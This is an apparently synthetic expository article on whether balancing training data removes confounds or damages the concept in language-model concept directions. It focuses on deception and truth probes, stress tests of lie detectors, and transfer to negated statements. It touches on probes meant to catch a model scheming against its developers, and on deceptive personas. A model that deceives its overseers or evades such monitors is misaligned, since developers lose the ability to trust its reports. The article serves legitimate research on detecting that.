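# Testing Confound Removal in Concept Directions by Transfer to New Settings

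## What is a concept direction, and why are its training data balanced?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers use to measure how strongly a concept, such as truth, deception or sentiment, is present in a text. They fit the vector on labelled examples, then score a new text by computing the dot product of the model's activations with the vector. Much of the interest comes from lie detection. If the activations differ between honest and dishonest answers, a monitor could flag a lie without looking up the facts.

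Labelled texts that differ in the concept nearly always differ in other ways too, such as length, wording, or whether they follow instructions, and those differences end up in the direction. Researchers therefore balance the training data by choosing or adding examples until the unwanted property no longer predicts the label. But a property that looks unwanted may be part of the concept. One proposed check is to test whether balancing makes the direction work better or worse in settings unlike its training data.

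### From activations to a direction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the activation h as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every block up to and including that layer. They read h at the last token of a text. A probe is a classifier trained on such activations, and a linear probe uses a direction w to give each activation the score w·h.

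Fitting w requires a contrastive dataset, in which one group of examples shows the concept and the other does not. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker use true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark; for sentiment, they use 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) focus on the two usual methods for computing a direction from such a dataset, and note that both can pick up irrelevant features of the data.

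The simpler way is the difference of class means:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ that of the negative ones. The difference μ₁ − μ₀ points from the negative average to the positive one and ignores how widely the examples scatter around them. Logistic regression instead chooses the w and threshold that make the training labels most probable, so its direction also depends on the scatter. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, that direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot.

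Real datasets usually have fewer examples than the activation has dimensions, so many different directions can separate the training examples perfectly. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports that logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested in an image-recognition network. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show which of the possible directions the regression found.

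The usual measure of a direction is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three lies score 5, 3 and 2, and three honest answers score 4, 1 and 0, there are nine pairs of a lie and an honest answer. The lie scores higher in seven of them, since the honest answer at 4 scores above two of the lies, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one 0.5.

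A direction with an AUROC below 0.5 still carries information, but it ranks the examples in reverse. Flipping the sign of every score in the example changes the AUROC to 2/9. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that reversing a score with AUROC a always gives 1 − a, so a direction at 0.05 separates the examples about as well as one at 0.95. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct answer always breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer always obeys it. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on DolusChat, a large collection of truthful and dishonest replies, had an AUROC of 0.032 for detecting correct answers, which means it separated the two groups very well, but by something that ran opposite to truth.

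### How a covariate gets in

A covariate is any property of the examples other than the label. To see how one enters a direction, suppose (this is a simplification) that each activation is a sum:

h = h₀ + c·a + ℓ·b + noise

The number c is 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones, and ℓ is the length in tokens. The vector a is the trace that deception leaves in the activation, and b is the trace of one extra token of length. If the noise averages out, subtracting the class means gives

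μ₁ − μ₀ = a + (mean length of deceptive examples − mean length of honest ones)·b

Suppose the deceptive examples average 60 tokens and the honest ones 40. The difference-in-means direction is then a + 20b, where a is the effect of deception on the activations and b is the effect of one extra token, so a new text can get a higher deception score just because it is long. If the average lengths are equal, the 20b term disappears. The score a·h of a text with activation h still shifts somewhat with length if a and b are not perpendicular, because balancing the data doesn't change the model's geometry. Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but it will generally also give some weight to a covariate that helps separate the classes.

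Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a covariate to test this effect. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to push its output toward a concept), and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic. On the skewed data, a direction computed from class means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means the same direction. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers manually removed the topic component, the score rose to 0.583, so that component seems to have caused the drop.

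However, a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that the score follows the covariate. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) concerns a bias score read from a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In the data behind the score, response length and the fairness label overlapped almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.996 between them. The researchers reasonably predicted that the score would track length, but their experiment contradicted this. Within one arm, length explained 1.0 percent of the variation in the score, while the label correlated with the score at 0.69.

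### Ways to balance

Matched pairs are the most direct remedy. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. Each pair presents one prompt in a shared template, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed, and the direction is the average difference in activation. The subtraction cancels whatever the two halves of a pair share and leaves whatever differs. *AmbiSteer* (2026) contrasts replies that acknowledge an ambiguity with replies that settle on one interpretation. It warns that two such replies may also differ a good deal in length and wording, so the difference in activation captures some of those differences too.

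Matching on one covariate can also unbalance another. von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, which spoke either as the ordinary assistant or as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The system prompt, the instruction given before a conversation, predicts the truth label perfectly, since every false answer comes with a persona prompt and no true answer does. To break the link, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. The prompt then no longer predicts the label, but the true answer is now less likely than the false one and goes against the prompt. They used these pairs for testing, where this imbalance makes the test harder, but in training data it would be a new confound.

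Resampling balances the classes using existing examples. In the length example, a researcher could discard the longest lies and the shortest honest answers, or weight the examples, until both classes have the same spread of lengths. This reduces the effective amount of data and works only where the classes overlap. Resampling cannot fix the persona collection, which contains no true answers under a persona prompt. Researchers can also balance only the properties they have thought to measure, and Xenos and colleagues note that hidden imbalances can survive even explicit balancing.

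If no examples of the missing combination exist, researchers have to create them. Von Klinski and colleagues started with simple true and false statements, presented as replies to a request for a fact. The true reply to such a request is normally also the obedient and the likely one. They then added "forced-opposite" questions, in which the system prompt orders the model to give the factually wrong answer. They included both answers and labeled each by factual correctness. In these examples the false answer is the obedient one, and it receives more than 99 percent of the probability that the model assigns to the two answers. The new examples make up a third of the data, so obedience still agrees with truth in about two-thirds of the examples. The correlation is weaker but still present, and a direction that tracked only obedience would get a third of the training set wrong.

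Reversing a covariate usually means adding a new kind of data, which also makes the training set larger. Jayabahu's experiments use a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer have the same labels. On rival trials they differ, so adding these trials, labelled with the true bit, separates the two. It also roughly doubles the number of training examples, from about 350 to 700, so Jayabahu cautions that the improvement can't be credited to separating the labels alone.

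### Which covariates are safe to remove?

All of these methods will remove whatever property the researcher names. Nothing in them depends on whether the property deserved to go.

A dataset of lies might consist of examples in which a user asks a question and wants the truth. In the honest examples, the reply is true. In the lies, the reply is false, the speaker intends to mislead, and the speaker disobeys the user's request. These three features occur together, so the difference of means is the sum of their effects, and the label "lie" covers all three.

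Disobedience is a confound here because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the concept of lying. A researcher can balance it by adding lies told under orders and honest answers given against orders. This seems harmless, since a lie told under orders is still a lie and the labels don't change. To balance intent, however, the researcher has to label false statements not meant to deceive as lies, and misleading but literally true statements as non-lies. This produces something like a direction for false content, which will flag honest mistakes. Balancing falsity instead produces a direction for intent, which will also flag misleading half-truths. If falsity or intent is a constitutive feature, meaning part of what makes something a lie, then balancing it is overcontrol, because it removes part of the concept as if it were a confound.

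Researchers can build data in which these features vary separately. In one set of examples from *Telling FIBS* (2026), a model plays either a deceptive or an honest persona through several exchanges, for instance as a battery lab answering a buyer's questions about a test result, and two other models judge whether the final answer is true. In one of the resulting groups, a deceptive persona tells no falsehood. With groups like this, a researcher can balance either falsity or intent against the other, depending on what the direction is for. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie whenever it contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say, even if the model is only playing a part, because the user sees the same false content either way. Under that definition, intent is a covariate like any other. But removing intent would defeat the purpose of a direction meant to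 catch a model scheming against its developers.

### Overcontrol in statistics

Statisticians have long had this problem. Adjusting for a confounder, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, removes bias. For example, coffee drinkers may have more lung cancer because more of them smoke, and comparing smokers with smokers corrects for this. But adjusting for a mediator, a variable on the causal path from exposure to outcome, introduces bias. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) defines overadjustment bias as control for a mediator or for a proxy that a mediator affects. In its example of about ten million American births, babies of mothers who smoked died in their first 28 days at 2.49 times the rate of other babies. Adjusting for birth weight lowered the ratio to 2.03. But smoking plausibly harms babies partly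 by stunting their growth, which birth weight reflects, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect under study.

The drop in the estimate isn't enough to tell whether that happened. Schisterman and colleagues observe that an analyst who picks covariates by how much they change the result would take the drop as a reason to adjust for birth weight, even though overadjustment would produce the same drop. Overadjustment can also make an effect look larger. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulate a population in which higher education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, raises the estimate to 13 points. They count matching and restriction as forms of adjustment alongside regression, so building a balanced dataset doesn't avoid the problem. They also insist that what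 counts as overadjustment depends on the stated target, much as with the definition of a lie.

Language-model researchers have also encountered the mediator version. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) sets aside a length-controlled result because the training under study had changed response length.

The parallel with epidemiology is loose in one respect, because intent to mislead, if it belongs to the concept, is part of it rather than a step on a causal path from a lie to something else. Psychology has a closer precedent. In *The Perils of Partialling*, Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006) discuss what happens when researchers take one questionnaire scale and subtract the variance it shares with another. For example, researchers might remove proactive aggression (unprovoked and instrumental) from reactive aggression (hostility in response to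 provocation). They write, "Partialling changes variables." Their main worry is that nobody can say with confidence what the remaining score measures, although papers keep using the old name for it.

This problem gets worse as the overlap between the scales increases. If two scales correlate at 0.50, partialling removes 25 percent of the variance, and the remainder still correlates at 0.866 with the original. At 0.90, it removes 81 percent. Partialling removes mostly reliable variance, so noise makes up more of what is left. When two scales with reliability 0.80 correlate at 0.75, the reliability of the remainder drops to 0.54. In most studies, the two aggression scales correlate at between 0.60 and 0.80. This is a problem for concept directions because the covariates that researchers most want to balance are the ones most strongly associated with the label.

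### Two explanations and one accuracy figure

If a researcher balances the training data on a covariate and the concept direction changes, the balancing may have removed a confound, making the new direction a purer measure of the concept. It may instead have removed part of the concept itself, which is called overcontrol. The new direction would then measure only the remaining part, even though it is still labeled as the whole concept.

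Accuracy on the training distribution can't show whether a covariate was a confound or half of the concept. The covariate helped to predict the label in the original data, so a direction that no longer uses it will tend to score lower there in either case. Balancing the data removes that predictive value, so ignoring the covariate then barely lowers accuracy, whichever it was.

High accuracy is also easy to achieve, even without examples of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes to detect objects, but only on pictures that did not contain those objects. The positive examples were pictures in which an ordinary probe had wrongly detected the object. The new probes averaged 74 percent accuracy at detecting the actual object, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. They relied mostly on features that tend to appear alongside the object.

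The starkest case comes from Jayabahu's game, where two probes on Llama-3.1-8B both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials. The first was fitted on the system prompt under test, and the second on a reference version of that prompt. On the same rival trials, the first probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986. More ally trials would not have exposed this difference, because the true bit and the called-for answer are the same in every ally trial.

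## How can transfer separate a removed confound from a damaged concept?

Jayabahu's two probes looked identical until the rival trials separated them. A transfer test examines balancing in the same way. Researchers fit one concept direction on the original data and another on the balanced data, then score both, without refitting, in target settings unlike the source data. If the covariate was a confound, its link to the label should fail in some of those targets, and the balanced direction should do better there. If balancing removed part of the concept, the balanced direction should do worse wherever the concept appears. But a confound's link to the label can also hold in a new setting, and then the two cases look the same.

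### The design, step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that disobedience is a confound in the dataset of lies in which every lie also disobeys the user's request. She fits the unbalanced direction on this dataset as it is, and the balanced direction after adding obedient lies and disobedient honest answers. Both directions should come from the same model, layer and token position, with the same fitting method and number of examples, so that only the balance of the data differs.

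Image-recognition researchers already use a similar method. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes training a network on all the data, then freezing its features and refitting only the final linear layer on a smaller set with equal numbers from every group. How the groups are balanced can affect the result. In a toy problem from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), discarding examples from the majority groups led the classifier to rely on the core feature. Reweighting the groups also worked, but it needed early stopping because accuracy on the worst group declined with further training.

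Next, the researcher freezes both directions. She can't use the target's labels to pick a better layer or to reverse the sign of the scores, because either choice would fit the direction to the target. She then scores both directions on held-out source data and on several targets, grouped by whether the covariate's link to the label is kept, absent or reversed. The link is kept if the model still disobeys the user when it lies, as when a customer asks for a straight answer and the model deceives him. It is absent if the model disobeys equally often when it lies and when it answers honestly. It is reversed if an operator has ordered the model to mislead people, so that the model obeys when it lies and disobeys when it answers honestly.

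| Covariate's link to the label in the target | Prediction if the covariate was a confound | Prediction if it was part of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Unbalanced direction scores higher | Unbalanced direction scores higher |
| Absent | Balanced direction scores higher | No such target without changing the labels |
| Reversed | Balanced direction scores higher, by a wide margin | No such target without changing the labels |

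The right-hand column needs explanation. If disobedience were part of what makes something a lie, an obedient falsehood wouldn't be a lie, and a target full of "obedient lies" would be mislabeled. A researcher who builds that target has already decided that disobedience isn't part of the concept. The two hypotheses therefore make predictions under the same labels only in the row where they agree. A feature might also belong to a concept without being present in every instance, in which case the link could be weak in some targets and the table would be less tidy.

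### A worked example

The sizes of these effects are easy to calculate in a small model. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a core feature and a covariate, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. In the source, the class means differ by 2 on each number. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) analyses a mixture of the same general form, in which the label shifts one group of features and a spurious attribute shifts another.

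For a direction w, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

Here δ is the gap between the class means in the test data, Σ is the covariance within each class, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The formula follows from the definition of AUROC as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between their scores has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, since each example contributes wᵀΣw. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives a more general version in which the two classes can have different covariances.

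Fitting by difference of means on the unbalanced data gives w = (2, 2). In the source, w·δ is 8 and the denominator is √16 = 4, so the AUROC is Φ(2), or 0.977. On balanced data, the covariate's gap is zero and the direction is w = (2, 0). Its AUROC is Φ(4/√8) = Φ(1.414), or 0.921, and remains the same however the covariate changes, because the covariate has no weight.

| Target | Covariate's gap | Unbalanced, w = (2, 2) | Balanced, w = (2, 0) |
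|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 2 | 0.977 | 0.921 |
| Link half as strong | 1 | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| Link absent | 0 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| Link reversed | −2 | 0.500 | 0.921 |

If the covariate's gap in the target is g, the unbalanced direction scores Φ(1 + g/2). Balancing therefore helps only when 1 + g/2 is below 1.414, which means g is below about 0.83. That is nearly 60 percent smaller than the source gap, so halving the gap isn't enough, as the second row of the table shows.

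A researcher can check this by ranking the target's examples using the covariate alone. The covariate's AUROC is Φ(g/√2), which is 0.921 in the source and about 0.72 at the break-even point. If disobedience alone has an AUROC of 0.75 in the target, balancing it away will lower the direction's AUROC there, whether or not disobedience is a confound. The break-even point also depends on how strong the covariate was in the source. For a core gap a and a source covariate gap b, the break-even point is a(√(a² + b²) − a)/b. With a core gap of 2, it is 0.47 for a weak covariate with a source gap of 1 and 1.24 for a strong one with a source gap of 4.

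A larger simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar result. Shape determines the label, and colour agrees with the label in up to 98 percent of training examples, but the colour cue is reversed in the test data. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from nearly 99 percent in training to 14 percent in the test, while a classifier that used only shape stayed near 85 percent in both.

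### The comparison measures the target

The difference in AUROC between the two directions comes entirely from g, the covariate's gap in the target. When g is 2, the scores are 0.977 and 0.921, whether the covariate is constitutive of the concept or is a confound that persists in the target. The comparison therefore measures whether the covariate still predicts the label in the target, not whether it belongs to the concept.

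A direction can even outperform the core feature in such targets without measuring the concept. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor using only setting-dependent features can beat the best stable predictor in every setting where those features are predictive enough. In the two-feature example, if the covariate's gap grows to 3 in some target, a direction that uses only the covariate has an AUROC of 0.983 there, compared with 0.921 for the core feature.

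The balanced direction's steady AUROC of 0.921 also depends on the assumptions, mainly that the noise in the two features is independent. If the noise has a correlation of 0.6, difference of means still gives (2, 0) on balanced data, but logistic regression gives a multiple of Σ⁻¹(2, 0), which points along (2, −1.2). This direction uses the covariate to cancel some of the noise in the core feature. Its AUROC on the balanced data is 0.961, by the formula for correlated markers in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026), a study of combining medical biomarkers. But in a target where the covariate's gap is 2 again, the negative weight brings the two classes' scores closer together, and the AUROC drops to 0.760. The unbalanced direction scores 0.943 in the same target. A researcher who saw only these numbers might well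 conclude that balancing had damaged the concept, though the direction still contains the core feature in full.

Activations usually have more dimensions than the dataset has examples, which creates another complication. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies noiseless regression where the spurious feature is computed from the core features and so adds no information. In its simplest example, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the only training example has z₂ = 0, so the data don't determine the weight on z₂. Without the spurious feature, the smallest weights that fit the data are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. Adding a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂ changes the smallest weights to 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which amounts to 2 on z₁ and α on z₂. The model with the spurious feature then gets every new case right if α is 2, but does worse than the model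 without it if α is −2.

Removing a spurious feature can help or hurt, depending on which parts of the core features vary in the target. Khani and Liang prove that, outside special cases, you can't tell which will happen from the spurious values and labels in the training and test data, even if the spurious feature and the label are statistically independent. In their experiments with images and online comments, removing the spurious feature raised accuracy by 30 percent for some groups and lowered it by 7 percent for others, and the average fell. They also found that removing hair colour from a classifier for celebrity photos made it more sensitive to earrings, another spurious cue. A balanced direction may likewise lose one confound and rely more on another.

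### Choosing targets

A target can be new in topic, style or language and still keep the confound. *Spawrious* (2023) makes this distinction for image benchmarks. The test pictures in one satellite-image benchmark were taken several years after the training pictures, so they are new but don't reverse any correlation. Two other benchmarks, on birds and on celebrities' hair colour, contain spurious correlations but have no unseen test domain.

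Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. X-rays of untreated patients would expose the problem, but X-rays from another hospital wouldn't if that hospital also photographs mostly treated patients. Similarly, moving a deception direction from lies about geography to lies about chemistry doesn't test whether it picks up disobedience if all the liars are still disobedient.

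*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many standard benchmarks have this flaw. Across models, better accuracy on the source usually goes with better accuracy on the target, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues read this as a sign that the benchmark doesn't contain a harmful change in spurious correlations, so it can't measure the benefit of removing them, though some researchers had found the pattern reassuring about such correlations. In a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. give one condition for a reliable target, which is that the non-causal correlation has reversed or become weak enough. This agrees with the break-even point in the two-feature example.

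In the example, increasing the covariate's weight from 0 to 2 raises the source AUROC from 0.921 to 0.977. The target AUROC also rises if the target keeps the covariate, but it falls to 0.841 if the covariate is uninformative there. A researcher with a few dozen directions from different layers or training runs could plot source scores against target scores. If the two rise together, the target probably isn't testing the confound.

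An even simpler check is whether the unbalanced direction performs worse in the target setting at all. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) treats the failure of ordinary training as a necessary property of a valid benchmark. Worse performance isn't enough to separate a removed confound from a damaged concept, though, because the target may be harder for every direction.

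Several targets are better than one, but researchers should report them separately. In the two-feature example, with nine targets that keep the covariate and one that reverses it, the unbalanced direction averages 0.929 and the balanced one 0.921, even though the unbalanced direction is at chance on the reversed target. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that pooling dissimilar test examples can produce accuracy on the line. The coloured-digits benchmark has the same structure on a smaller scale, with three domains whose colour–label correlations are +90, +80 and −90 percent. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on the first two domains and badly on the third.

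### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the balanced direction's score in the target with the unbalanced direction's score, the score of a probe trained on the target, and a floor computed from wording alone, and repeats the comparison over several seeds and several targets. Without the unbalanced direction's score, we can't tell whether balancing contributed to a low score.

A probe trained on the target setting shows how well a linear direction could do there. Suppose the balanced direction scores 0.92 in the source and 0.75 in the target. If the target-trained probe scores 0.95, the balanced direction is far below what a linear direction can achieve in the target. If the probe scores only 0.78, most of the drop comes from the target being harder, since even a direction trained there does only slightly better.

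However, a target-trained probe can use the target's own confounds. In the reversed target of the two-feature example, such a probe would learn w = (2, −2) and score 0.977. The balanced direction's 0.921 would look like a shortfall, even though the 0.056 gap comes entirely from the probe's use of the reversed covariate. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports the same problem in experiments with clinical data. A model trained in the test environment scored exceptionally well by relying completely on the spurious correlation there, and the paper notes that this model would transfer very poorly.

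The best achievable score also depends on how broadly the researcher defines the target. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single universal deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. The paper attributes 70.6 percent of the variance in probe performance to the prompt used to build the training pairs. Repeating a transfer test with new random seeds but the same prompt would miss most of that variation.

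### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the baselines into a formula. The paper isn't about balancing, but it deals with a problem that every transfer test has, which is that the same probe score can mean different things on different data. Let T be the quantity that a probe predicts, O some restricted information, such as the wording of a text, and I everything the model received. Garg measures predictions by R², the share of the variance in T that they explain, and defines

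floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

share of headroom recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / headroom

Var(T | O) is the uncertainty about T that remains once O is known, so the floor is the best R² possible from O alone. A probe can score below the floor, but only a score above it is evidence, on its own, that the activations contain something about T beyond O. The ceiling is the best R² possible from the full input. No probe on the model's activations can exceed it, because the model computes its activations from that input.

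Garg tested the method on small transformers that learned to do meta-analysis, combining the results of 32 scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate of the same effect and a sampling variance σ². The true effects also vary between studies by a hidden amount τ², which the network has to infer from the scatter of the estimates. The probe had to predict the logarithm of the studies' total precision, Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The restricted information was the sampling variances, and the full information added the estimates. Because Garg wrote the data-generating process, the floor and ceiling could be computed exactly.

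Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance made up a median of 71 percent of each study's total variance, up from 31 percent.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell further, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about 0.8 of the headroom. The share varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between seeds, so its small rise isn't meaningful. A direct probe for τ² showed the same pattern, with R² falling from 0.64 to 0.34 while the share held at 0.84 and 0.85. Garg concludes that the scores fell because the data had lost information, not because the representation had. I find this convincing for what a probe can decode, but it doesn't show that the network handled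 the shift well.

Its prediction error rose twelvefold. Compared with the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ², it went from within 3 percent to about double.

Headroom can shrink because the floor rises, which happens if T comes to depend less on the hidden quantity, or because the ceiling falls, which happens if the evidence about that quantity gets weaker. Most of the loss here came from the lower ceiling. For a deception direction, the floor would rise in a target setting where liars use telltale phrases, and the ceiling would fall in one where the replies are too short to show what the speaker intended.

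Comparing the probe only with the floor would not have shown this. Garg also measured how much R² improves when a linear probe receives the activations in addition to O, a method called conditional probing. The gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which alone would again suggest damage, but the headroom for linear probes also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33.

Normalizing helps compare one direction's scores across targets, but it doesn't change which of two directions scores higher in a given target, since both have the same ceiling there and, if the researcher uses a common floor, the same floor. The normalized score also depends on what the researcher puts into O. Garg shows this with a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where each move can flip the opponent's discs. A linear probe for the colour of each square was 74 percent accurate. Measured against a floor based only on the square's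 position and the move number, it recovered 33 percent of the headroom. When the floor also included who placed each disc, but ignored flips, the probe scored below it. Putting a covariate into O discounts whatever it can predict, whether it is a confound or part of the concept, so choosing O raises the same question as choosing what to balance.

### Transfer floors for truth directions

Garg also computed floors for the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for two Llama-2 models. Each floor is the score of a classifier that uses only short runs of characters and words in each statement, without a language model. Within a single dataset, these classifiers were close to chance on most topics, but they reached 97 to 99 percent on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. The score of a probe trained and tested on those statements is therefore little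 evidence of anything beyond patterns in the text.

To test transfer, Garg trained the wording classifier on the same source data as the probe and tested it unchanged on the target. All figures are accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

| Source | Target | Wording-only floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
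| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

These floors help sort targets by whether the link between wording and truth is absent or reversed. The link is absent for translations, because wording learned from number comparisons is useless for judging them. The probes' 97 percent accuracy there can't come from wording, and it recovers 94 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling of 1. The link reverses between "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences, because the number words that make one kind true make the other false. On that transfer, the 13B model's probe was wrong almost as consistently as the wording classifier, and the 70B model's probe was near chance.

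The 0.35 for negated cities is less reliable. Each negated statement repeats a city and country from the source with "not" inserted and the label flipped. The selected classifier had memorized some of those pairs, which made it wrong on the target, while a linear classifier scored 0.47, near chance. When the floor is far below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of calculating a share of headroom.

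The normalized scores for language models are approximate. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which tends to understate the share recovered, while a stronger wording classifier could raise the floor and lower the share. The share also becomes unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. For published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a conversation, a classifier using only wording reached 92 to 98 percent accuracy, about as high as the probes. When Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent on the three attributes with data from both models. The classifier had therefore relied partly on the writing style of the model that produced the conversations.

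A wording floor also accounts only for wording. The classifiers contain no knowledge of the world, so they can't detect whether a language model would assign a statement high probability. True statements are often likely, so a direction that tracked likelihood could transfer from number comparisons to translations even with the wording floor at 0.49.

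## Do truth directions carry over to negated statements, new domains and other languages?

A direction that tracked likelihood instead of truth would misclassify sentences that are likely but false, and adding "not" produces many such sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used sentences like this in *The Geometry of Truth* to check whether their truth directions tracked truth or likelihood.

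### Likelihood and negation

For each dataset, they calculated the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to it.

| Statements | Correlation of likelihood with truth |
|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

The likelihood a language model assigns to a statement correlates positively with truth in the affirmative datasets and negatively in the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, using 10,000 texts that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the translations, where likely statements are nearly always true, and worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. In Garg's transfer tests,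 probes trained on cities and negated cities classified negated translations almost perfectly. Likelihood and truth correlate at −0.89 on the negated translations, so a likelihood direction couldn't have produced that result.

As Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, the check can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for "commonly believed", because all the curated statements are simple and uncontroversial.

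They took the idea of negating statements from Levinstein and Herrmann, who had used it to challenge an earlier lie detector by Azaria and Mitchell. That detector was a small neural network trained to classify activations as true or false, using only affirmative statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier lost roughly 20 percent of its accuracy when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the network had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

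Marks and Tegmark suggested that the feature might be how closely the names in a statement are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are. In affirmative statements about cities, close association goes with truth, but negation reverses this. For example, "Paris is not in France" joins two associated names and is false. Training on both kinds of statement should then weaken the association feature and improve transfer, even though the negated statements contain no new facts.

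Their results fit this. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised average accuracy on other datasets, mostly by improving accuracy on negated statements about translations. This is a modest success, because the training data now included the word "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to training data made up of "larger than" statements also raised accuracy, though the test sets looked nothing like number comparisons.

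Better classification didn't always mean more influence on the model. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false translations and measured how far this shifted the model toward labeling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled them true as confidently as it does true translations. In Llama-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from cities scored 0.77, and adding negated cities to the training data raised this to 0.85. For number comparisons, balancing the data with the opposite statements made the classifier more accurate on the same translations but lowered the steering score from 0.71 to 0.26. Even the likelihood direction scored 0.70.

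### Two directions in one probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure under negation with a simple model of the activations. They approximate each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

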